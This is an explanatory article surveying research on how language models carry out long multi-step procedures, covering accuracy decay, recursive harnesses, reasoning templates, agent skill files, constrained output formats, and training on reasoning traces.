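Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Larger size did little to prevent the drop, and Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b were among six models that lost more than 55 percentage points. Allowing steps to use values from up to seven steps back, rather than only the most recent step, lowered average accuracy by another 24 points. Accuracy was also about 35 points lower for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction.

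Many of the long responses were incomplete. As the procedure grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of responses that showed fewer steps than the procedure contained rose by 54 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 46 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It barely changed for gpt-oss-120b, but that model often answered without showing any steps. The share of responses with an answer that the scoring software could read fell by about 25 points on average. Since a missing answer counts as wrong, this could account for more than half of the fall in accuracy, although many of those responses might have been wrong anyway.

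The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It includes instructions to show every intermediate step and to output only the final answer. A model that follows the second instruction has to do the calculation without writing anything down. The prompt also uses 42 to illustrate the format, and in one of the printed responses Olmo-3-7B-Think answers 42. Given the procedure in the table, Mistral-7B answered 12, then worked through every step correctly to reach 8, but gave 12 again instead of using that result.

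The scoring is also harsh on multiplication. Some of the correct answers are around 10^190, and a response has to match the reference program's result to three decimal places. With decimal inputs, that program keeps only about 16 significant digits, so an exact answer could still be marked wrong.

Some addition problems are too easy to show much about how well a model follows steps. In the simplest setting, each step combines the latest value with *y*. If every operation is addition, the answer after *n* steps is *x* + *ny*, which a model can calculate without going through the steps.

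### Why the average falls so slowly

These figures look bad for the models, but a constant error rate would have made them far worse. Under the *p*^*n* formula, an accuracy of 63% at 5 steps means that *p* is about 0.912, so at 95 steps

0.63^(95/5) = 0.63^19 ≈ 0.00015

or about 0.02%. The observed figure of 20% is more than a thousand times higher.

One reason is that the average combines very different models. Across all lengths, Mistral-7B scored 1.5% and Olmo-3-7B-Think 2.0%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.6% and gpt-oss-120b 60.0%. Two made-up groups of models show what this does to the average:

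| Group | Accuracy per step | At 5 steps | At 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the models | 99.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% |
| Two thirds of the models | 85.5% | 45.7% | almost 0% |
| Average | | 63.0% | 20.7% |

Each group follows the formula exactly, and the average still comes out close to the real figures. The weak models have almost all failed by 95 steps, so the average then depends on the strong ones. In general, if model *i* has accuracy *a*ᵢ at 5 steps, the formula predicts an average of

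mean(*a*ᵢ^19) ≥ (mean *a*ᵢ)^19

at 95 steps, and the gap can be enormous when the models differ. Mixing easy and hard problems has the same effect even for a single model, and these problems ranged from repeated addition to long multiplication.

Some failures are also unrelated to length. A model that copies the 42 from the prompt is as likely to get a 5-step problem wrong as a 95-step one. Suppose 30% of responses failed in such ways at every length. The rest would then be right 90% of the time at 5 steps, and the formula would predict an overall accuracy of about 9% at 95 steps instead of 0.02%. Shortcuts like *x* + *ny* also slow the drop in accuracy, because the number of calculations no longer grows with the number of steps.

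Panda and colleagues found little sign in the answers that models notice and correct their mistakes, which could have explained the slow fall. Some responses gave several answers, but counting any correct one instead of just the first raised accuracy by only about 0.03 points. Measuring how reliable a single step is would require a separate curve for each model on one type of problem.

### Splitting the work into short calls

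If models make more mistakes as the text grows, one remedy is to give them less text at a time. Zhou and colleagues tried this in 2022. Each step of their procedure contains everything the next step needs, so when the model ran out of room, they kept only the last completed step and started a new call from there.

They also passed the sums in word problems to a second copy of Codex, whose prompt contained the addition algorithm. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of sums done correctly rose from 61.9% to 98.4%. But the share of problems Codex set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the special markers for calling the second copy interfered with its reasoning.

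Current systems let the model decide how to divide the work. A harness is the software that controls what text goes into each call to a model and what happens to the output. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed a harness that keeps a long input outside the prompt. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and to call itself on short pieces. For instance, to count how many of 10,000 questions are about sports, it might write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a new call and adds up the results.

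Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that this turns an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. Each call gets a short input of a kind the model can already handle, even if the whole task is longer than anything in its training. They describe these calls as "locally in-distribution". The loop is the same for 10,000 questions as for 500, so the model that writes it doesn't need to generalize to longer inputs in the usual sense.

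Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, was trained by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often improved more on the short tasks than on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its scores on long tasks rose closely in step with its training scores. A harness that could run code but not make recursive calls did well on tasks that code alone can solve, such as following links in a graph, but worse on tasks that required reading and judging each piece of text.

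Letting the model make further calls wasn't enough either. Another harness also allowed them, but the model learned habits that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed number of pieces or writing out long lists by hand. The method that training rewards must therefore also work on longer inputs.

On eight harder sets of tasks, training on the short versions helped much less, raising the average score of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to 48.5 within the recursive harness. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples of each kind of task, work out a program for dividing it up, and build artificial tasks that the same program would solve. After fine-tuning on about 9,500 reasoning traces from these artificial tasks, the model averaged 58.5, used about a third as many turns, and made at least one further call in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%. A model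 can therefore learn a given way of dividing a task and apply it to new material. The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because a stronger model had chosen the method with the test tasks in mind.

The clearest test of splitting gave the model four tasks in a row, and it had to solve each one to receive the next. The researchers chose 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time on their own. If putting tasks in a series didn't make them harder, the model would complete about 90% of the series (0.975^4). The table shows the results for this model and for the original model, which solved the same tasks 57.7% of the time on their own.

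| How the model handled the series | Original Qwen3.8-27B | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 19.3% | 55.2% |
| With a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a new call | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| After further training to do so | 9.9% | 77.5% |

By default, the trained model worked through all four tasks in one growing text and completed far fewer series than its skill on single tasks would suggest. Training it to solve one task and hand the rest to a new call to the model closed most of this gap. Telling it to do so without this training made its results worse. The same training hurt the original model, which suggests that splitting helps only when a model can already do the parts reliably.

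Problems also differ in how easily they divide. On LongCoT, a test of long chains of dependent reasoning steps, the recursive harness reportedly did worse than the model alone in most cases. Zhang expected the opposite and questions the result in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. A model might also learn one way of combining results and apply it where it doesn't belong. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) found that the trained model used the wrong strategy no more often than the untrained one. The only difference in accuracy that suggested harm changed size with the random seed.

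## Templates and written procedures for reasoning and for agents

A prompt can spell out every step of addition or the Tower of Hanoi because both have complete algorithms. Most professional work, such as reviewing a program or scheduling a hospital's operating rooms, has no such algorithm. A written procedure for this work can list the questions to answer in order, but the model still has to find the answers.

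### Early templates for dividing a problem

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues proposed least-to-most prompting in 2022. The model first lists simpler problems that lead up to the given problem, then solves them in order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. They tested this on SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. With 14 examples, an OpenAI code model got at least 99% right, even on the part of the test that measures length generalization. It got 16% on that part with ordinary worked examples.

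Plan-and-Solve, from Wang, Xu and colleagues in 2023, uses no examples. Its prompt is an instruction to understand the problem, make a plan and then carry it out. On six sets of arithmetic problems, text-davinci-003 averaged 76.7% accuracy with a detailed version of this prompt, compared with 70.4% with "Let's think step by step". In Self-Discover, published in 2024, the model builds its own reasoning template. It chooses general methods from a list, such as breaking a problem into parts, then adapts them to the task and arranges them into a form that it fills in for each problem. This raised GPT-4's accuracy by up to 32 percentage points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

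These gains came from models that are now obsolete. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Plan-and-Solve did not noticeably change accuracy or output length in Qwen3 reasoning models, presumably because such models already plan without being told to.

Their own template saved computation instead. GPT-5 mini first sorted the facts in each problem into numbered fields, and the reasoning model received only those fields. Qwen3-32B then generated about 2,300 tokens per MATH-500 problem instead of 4,400 and scored the same. But a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, so the score might not reflect some loss of reliability.

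### A template for comparing two patches

A template for one kind of task can require checks that a model would otherwise skip. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) presents a template for comparing two code changes, or patches, for the same bug. The model has to decide whether the two patches would pass and fail the same tests.

The model worked as an agent, meaning a harness ran it in a loop. At each step the model chose an action, such as opening a file, and the harness carried it out and added the result to the text. The agent could search and read the whole project but couldn't run its code.

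One of the bugs is in Django, a framework for building websites. Django printed two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000, and two patches tried to fix this:

- Patch 1: `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`
- Patch 2: `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`

Both patches should turn the year 476 into 76. Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100. Patch 1 calls `format` and keeps the last two characters of the result. Python's built-in `format` would return "0476", but the Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, and Python uses that one instead. Patch 1 therefore crashes when it passes in the number 476. With an ordinary prompt, the agent wrongly concluded that the patches were equivalent.

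The template has five main fields:

| Field | What the agent has to write | Applied to the Django patches |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Two patches are equivalent if the project's tests pass and fail identically with both | Similar-looking code isn't enough |
| Premises | What each patch changes and what the tests check | Both patches change how the year is printed, and a test covers years before 1000 |
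| Trace for each test | Whether the test passes with each patch, with the path the program takes | Patch 1 calls Django's `format` with a number and crashes, while Patch 2 returns 76 |
| Counterexample | A test that separates the patches, or an argument that none exists | The test for years before 1000 fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2 |
| Conclusion | The definition applied to the traces | Not equivalent |

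The trace field matters most here because, to complete it properly, the agent has to find out which `format` function Python would call. The agent's published answer also has headings for function definitions and Python's rules about names, which the published template lacks. Either the prompt for this case was more specific or the agent added those checks itself, so the example doesn't show which instruction led to the discovery.

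On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 88.8% with the template. The average number of steps rose from about 10 to 28.

Most of the improvement came from pairs of patches that were equivalent. The reported percentages imply 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones, so the template added 15 correct answers in the first group and 3 in the second. The Django case, where the agent found a hidden difference, is therefore not typical of the improvement. More often, the template seems to have stopped the agent from treating a harmless difference as important.

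By the same arithmetic, 12 of the 19 remaining errors were pairs that the agent called equivalent when they weren't. Typically, the agent hadn't followed all the relevant code or had overlooked something a test checked.

Ugare and Chandra also tested the model on a more ordinary sample of 200 patches that an AI agent had written, half of them correct. The task was to determine whether each patch was equivalent to the known correct fix.

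| How the model worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call with the patches and the files they change | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent with an ordinary prompt | 84.5% (21 steps) | 87.0% (20 steps) |
| Agent with the template | 91.5% (43 steps) | 93.0% (38 steps) |

Opus 4.5 still got 14 of the 200 wrong with the template. In some cases it assumed what a function did instead of following the code as the template required. In others it guessed an outside library's behavior from its function names, or noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it. These errors show that the template doesn't prevent skipped cases and unsupported claims, although Ugare and Chandra describe it as a certificate that does. Nothing checks the contents of a field, so the agent can write down a trace it never carried out.

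### Whether the template or the extra reading explains the gain

With the template, the agent took almost three times as many steps on the difficult pairs, so any prompt that made it read more code might have worked just as well. Ugare and Chandra didn't test this directly, for example by having an agent take 28 steps without the template, but some of their other results help answer the question.

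Exploration alone did little for Opus 4.5 on the 200 patches. It scored 87.5% in a single call with the changed files and 87.0% after about 20 steps of exploration with an ordinary prompt. On 15 questions about how code behaves, the template raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 84.2% to 84.8%, even though it took about 25 steps instead of 18.

A similar template also helped when the model could not explore. Opus 4.5 received a failing test and all the relevant code in one call, and had to name up to five places where the bug might be. The share of bugs it fully located rose from 55.6% to 63.9%. Judging by these percentages, the sample was probably 36 bugs, which would make the gain three bugs. When the agent could explore, the template raised its score from 60.5% to 72.1%.

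On a larger set of 90 bugs, the template raised Opus 4.5's score from 43.3% to 47.8% but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 31.1% to 30.0%. The benefit is therefore less consistent than the paper claims.

The template most likely helps by directing what the agent reads. An agent that must explain why a test fails has a reason to open the file that determines the result, while an agent told only to read more may open the wrong files. Careful tracing can also mislead. On one question, Opus 4.5 traced five functions and found a real edge case, but it missed that later code already handled the case and confidently gave a wrong answer.

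### Skill files

A template in a prompt applies to the task at hand. Companies and programmers now also keep libraries of written procedures for agents, called skill files. A skill is a folder with a main text file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, reference documents or worked examples. The agent first sees only each skill's name and a one-line description. If a skill looks relevant, the agent opens the instructions and can then run any scripts.

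In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills. The main file is typically short, with a median of about 1,200 tokens, and about 60% of the skills they could download contain only that file.

One benchmark tests whether skills help agents on 87 tasks from areas such as finance, engineering and science. Each task comes with one or more skills that people selected and reviewed, and a program checks whether the result is correct. In one task, the agent has to find river stations at risk of flooding. The skill names the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use for this and gives the function calls for fitting it. Agents improvised and passed 1.9% of the time without the skill, compared with 68.5% when they had it.

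For three agents, Li, Chen and colleagues also tested skills that the model had written for itself:

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills added 18 to 25 points here. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, they raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Gains for the same model varied by harness. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

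These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The benchmark's rules required tasks to be significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. The skills also came from the top quarter on the researchers' own quality score, averaging 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. Because a skill adds text to the prompt, part of the benefit could come from the extra relevant material rather than the procedure. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a control text of equal length.

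Even these selected skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others steered the agent away from a better approach of its own or towards software it couldn't debug.

Shorter instructions also went with larger gains. Tasks whose skills had compact or medium-length instructions gained 19 to 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points. However, this compares different tasks, so differences between the tasks themselves could explain part of the gap.

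### Skills that models write for themselves

In the February 2026 version of *SkillsBench*, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points across five models. The June version reports much larger losses, of 8.1 to 11.5 points.

In the February experiment, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task. The June experiment used newer models and split the work into two sessions. One agent wrote the procedures without solving the task, and a fresh agent had to solve it with only those procedures.

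The later losses don't show that the models wrote bad procedures. Li, Chen and colleagues examined a small number of runs with unusually large differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. That would explain why the skills didn't help, but not why the score fell below the one without skills. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared a single run, writing the skill sometimes used up the time needed for the task.

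When an agent did read a self-written skill, it could repeat a mistake in it. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written skill listed the scan's units as millimeters and included a conversion, which made the answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The researchers later changed the scoring program to also accept answers based on millimeters, so the error was partly due to an unclear task.

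The clearest success was misleading because the first agent's notes amounted to an answer key. On a task about fixing a website, the agent wrote down the faulty components and the details that the scoring program would check.

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found that generated skills often beat handwritten ones. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks in six professional roles. The model answered in a single call, without tools or retries, and the researchers put the skill directly into the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 passed every test in a task:

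| Role | No skill | Handwritten | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 42.0% | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Generative AI engineer | 40.0% | 43.1% | 40.0% |
| Project manager | 38.5% | 44.6% | 33.8% |
| Infrastructure engineer | 50.0% | 48.7% | 56.3% |

Across 13 models and these four roles, the generated skill beat the handwritten one in 37 of 52 comparisons and tied in 2. Belikova and colleagues report a small average improvement over no skill, 2.8 points, but they count only the better kind of skill for each model, which makes the average higher than it would be for either kind alone.

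The results on the two benchmarks are largely compatible. On AFTER, the model didn't have to find the skill or spend part of its run writing it, which were two of the main problems on SkillsBench. AFTER's handwritten skills were also a weaker baseline, often leading to lower scores than using no skill, while the curated skills on SkillsBench accompanied tasks chosen because they needed them. The results suggest that a model can write a useful general procedure, but that having an agent write one just before a task is a poor way to get it.

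Belikova and colleagues also tested whether a skill remains useful outside the setting that produced it. They used records of earlier attempts to revise a skill for handling PDF files, producing one version for project managers and another for data scientists. Each version improved results in its own role, by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but lowered results in the other role by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries of PDFs, while data scientists needed to extract data from them.

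Skills generalized better when the researchers revised them using attempts by several models. Accuracy on a test across models was 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% when all the attempts came from one model. A written procedure can therefore overfit much as a trained model does, by keeping details that worked only in the examples behind it.

### When a written procedure helps

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how skills change an agent's behavior. They turned records of five earlier attempts at a task into either a cleaned-up log or a skill. They compared agents that had the log, the skill or neither in 528 matched sets of runs.

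Agents with a skill succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for agents with no help and 55.9% for agents with the log. The skill's advantage over the log was about 6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). The skill and the log came from the same attempts, so how the experience is written down evidently matters. Agents with the log ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for those with a skill, perhaps because the log still contained dead ends.

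The average gain over no help is small, but results depend heavily on the attempts used to make the skills. With GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, skills made from five successful attempts raised the success rate from 59% to 75%, while skills made from five failures lowered it to 52%.

An AI judge then labeled how each skill had affected the run. It labeled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchor", meaning that the skill supplied a usable order of steps, a checklist or a way to verify the result. It labeled only 4.5% "knowledge injection", meaning that the skill supplied facts the agent lacked. Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills mainly stabilize an agent's actions.

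That conclusion may hold only for skills made from an agent's own attempts, which can't contain much that the agent couldn't find out. An expert can add knowledge the agent lacks, and some of the largest gains on SkillsBench came from skills that named the right data source, statistical method or file format. People also checked the judge's categories of success and failure, but apparently not its labels for how skills work.

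Skills reduced setup and formatting failures more than errors in the algorithm. Failures in setting up the software fell from 5.3% of runs without skills to 0.2% with them, and wrongly formatted output fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills also introduced a new problem, with the agent misapplying or ignoring the guidance in 10% of runs.

In practice, an agent also has to pick the right skill from a library. When Jiang and colleagues increased the library from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were intended for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate still rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%, perhaps because related skills also contained useful steps.

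Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, tested whether skills help with harder planning problems. Their 107 tasks come from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and surgery schedules. To pass, a solution must be feasible, meaning it obeys every rule, and also good enough. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 once without skills, once with four general skills and once with nine skills written by experts.

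| Difficulty | Feasible, no skills | Feasible, general skills | Feasible, expert skills | Passed, no skills | Passed, general skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 tasks) | 81% | 69% | 84% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Medium (41 tasks) | 66% | 68% | 59% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Hard (34 tasks) | 24% | 32% | 35% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

Skills helped the agent find feasible solutions to hard problems, but the general skills lowered its pass rate on easy ones. Across all problems, expert skills turned 8 failures into passes and 12 passes into failures. After a single run, a pass rate should correspond to a whole number of tasks. The reported rates for expert skills don't, so the table leaves them out.

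The evidence that skills help on hard tasks but hurt on easy ones is weak. The 3-point gain from general skills on hard tasks amounts to one extra task. In three runs under identical conditions, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only 1 every time. Expert skills increased the number of hard tasks with feasible solutions from 8 to 12, which is somewhat more convincing.

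The individual runs show more clearly why a procedure helps or harms. On the 8 tasks that the agent passed only with expert skills, it ran about 13 more commands on average with them than without, and worked about 3 minutes longer. On the 12 tasks that it failed only with the skills, it ran fewer than 2 extra commands. When designing a network of cycle paths, the agent without skills spent 257 seconds on an exact solution and got full marks. With the skills, it limited the exact search to about a minute, switched to an approximate method and scored zero.

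In a food production task, an agent's plan passed 516 checks in the agent's own checker but exceeded Tuesday's limit on chicken. The agent had left this limit out of both its model and its checker. A final "verify the result" step in a procedure adds little if the agent checks the result against its own misunderstanding of the task.

Whether a procedure helps also depends on which agent uses it. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses. On 37% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, but agents also struggled in the recorded runs with procedures they couldn't carry out or adapt.

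They also found that, among published skills for the same task, the one whose description best matched the task was often not the most useful. Ranking the skills by whether they supported the operations the task required raised the pass rate of the top-ranked skill by 4 to 6 points.

A written procedure is therefore most useful when it contains a step or fact that the agent can use but would otherwise miss. A strong agent may already have a better method for a familiar task, and the procedure can replace that method with a worse one.

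### What a fixed output format costs

Some templates also specify the format of the output. Programs that use a model's answers often need them in JSON, a text format with named fields and strict punctuation. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

If *V* is the set of tokens that the format allows next, constrained decoding changes the probability of each allowed token *t* to

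*p*(*t* | text so far) / Σ *p*(*v* | text so far)

where the sum runs over all *v* in *V*. Every other token gets probability zero. Suppose a model would begin with "First" 90% of the time and with an opening brace 10% of the time. If the format allows only the brace, the model now always starts with it, and has to continue from an opening it would rarely have chosen. A response's opening can matter a great deal, as the two-token experiment with Olmo-3-7B showed.

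*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separately measured how asking for JSON and enforcing it affected accuracy in three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for the older Llama-3.1-8B.

By contrast, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that enforcing a format consistently improves results when the prompt specifies that same format and the scoring accepts it. In that case, the blocked responses would have been invalid anyway. The paper still finds that reasoning inside JSON can be less accurate than reasoning in ordinary text.

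This suggests that much of the damage comes from restricting the reasoning, and the damage can be severe in older models. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), asking for JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 28. When the researchers forced GPT-4o-mini to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call, its accuracy was only 10%. It filled in the function's fields without writing any reasoning first, and its typical response shrank from 752 tokens to 328. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) similarly argues that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out partial results that a rigid format has no place for, so they can produce valid JSON that contains a wrong answer.

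*The Format Tax* (2026) reports that structured output lowers the accuracy of most open models but has almost no effect on recent closed ones. Letting the open models reason freely before they produce the structured answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) builds this into the software, which lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token and then enforces the format.

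A reasoning template doesn't have to have the same drawback. In Ugare and Chandra's template, the agent writes ordinary sentences in each field and reaches the conclusion last, so it can still reason before it answers. A template that put the conclusion first would make the model answer before writing the steps that might have changed its answer.

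## Training on worked solutions

Fine-tuning on worked solutions has a lasting effect on a model, while a worked example or skill file affects it only when included in the prompt. A training set can also hold thousands of solutions. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely than prompting to teach a model a new procedure, although it may just make the model more likely to use one it already has.

### What fine-tuning minimizes

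Each training item consists of a problem, *x*, and a reasoning trace, *y*, that ends with the answer. At every position in the trace, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Training lowers the loss

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the trace. Suppose a trace for 182 + 376 has reached "8 + 7 =" and the next token is "15". If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the token adds 0.11 to the loss. If the model gave it only 0.1, it adds 2.30. The software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of items.

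The formula does not depend on whether a step is true, so a trace containing "8 + 7 = 16" trains the model to write 16. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the trace, not from its own output, so it gets no practice recovering from mistakes unless the traces contain some.

Before training, developers usually discard traces whose final answer does not match the known answer, but this filter does not check the reasoning steps.

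### Traces from people, stronger models and the model itself

People can write the traces, but thousands of careful solutions are expensive. A program can generate traces only if somebody already knows a general method for solving the problems. Many recent datasets instead contain traces from a strong reasoning model, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes these as a practical way to give smaller models reasoning ability without reinforcement learning. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

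A model can also supply its own traces. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this loop:

1. Put a few worked examples in the prompt and have the model attempt every problem in the training set.
2. Keep the traces that end with the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the traces that reach the answer, but delete the hint.
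4. Fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept, then start again with the new model.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. STaR without the hints in step 3 reached 68.8%. On GSM8K, STaR raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

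Addition gives better evidence that the model learned something new. With examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written steps. After later training that included longer sums, the model also solved many sums with nine and ten digits, which it had never seen.

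The loop can keep unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer, and guessing alone gets a five-option question right about 20% of the time. In some traces, the model only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts, more bad traces passed the filter, and on addition the written steps became nonsense. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some problems, and the older GPT-2 couldn't get it to work even on addition. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, adds that the method often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

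### Reinforcement learning with a minimal template

STaR is close to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a standard way to raise the average reward is to make each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. Wrong attempts then have no effect on training, as in STaR, which filters them out.

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, a model trained to reason without any worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between markers. A program checked each answer by matching it or running the code. The required format is a template only in a weak sense, because it specifies where the reasoning goes but not what steps to take.

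For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. An attempt with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

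Unlike fine-tuning, which specifies every token of a solution, this method only ranks whole attempts. The model has to come up with the steps itself, so training can't reward an approach the model never tries.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that training for the final model therefore began with fine-tuning on thousands of readable traces. Next came reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples (according to the survey), including the model's own best attempts, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, including the R1-Distill models that Wang, Liang and colleagues tested with worked examples in the prompt.

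Rewarding correct answers has the same weakness as STaR's filter, since an invalid argument can end in a correct answer. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewarded individual parts of the reasoning on logic problems. The model had to argue separately that a statement was true, that it was false and that the premises didn't settle it. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the first two arguments. Average gains over the strongest alternative were 6.4% for Qwen3-4B, 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8% for Qwen3-8B. The full method also lets the model repair failed proofs during the test, so training may not account for all of these gains.

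### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

If fine-tuning copies whatever is in the traces, errors in them should do a lot of damage. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They took 4,618 traces with correct answers from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in different ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

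The model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 56.7% to 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces. Training on an equal number of traces that all ended in wrong answers still raised it to 63.1%. The table shows the other results, with the share of digits, keywords or steps affected in brackets. The keywords were phrases like "wait" and "let me think again", and the researchers removed the sentences that contained them.

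| Change to the traces | Some | More | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5% (20%) | 62.0% (70%) | 2.7% |
| Keywords removed | 62.3% (20%) | 65.9% (50%) | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% (33%) | 57.2% (67%) | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% (33%) | 53.5% (67%) | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7% (33%) | 52.0% (67%) | 44.5% |

Wrong answers probably did little harm because a long trace can go wrong in one place and still contain many sound steps. The loss function may explain the result for digits. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% unchanged, plus 7% replaced by the same digit), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is therefore still the best guess, and the model could already calculate before this training. When every digit is random, all ten are equally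 likely and the model learns to write random numbers.

Shuffling removes the link between one step and the next, which is harder for the model to fill in. The loss trains the model to continue from the previous steps, but in a shuffled trace those steps don't predict well what follows. After this training, over 92% of responses began with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other traces referred to a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

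Deleting steps also shortened the traces, which could explain part of that loss. But copying the style of long reasoning was evidently not enough, because the model trained with 67% of the steps deleted scored lower even though it still wrote nine times as much text as the original model and used 45 times as many reasoning keywords.

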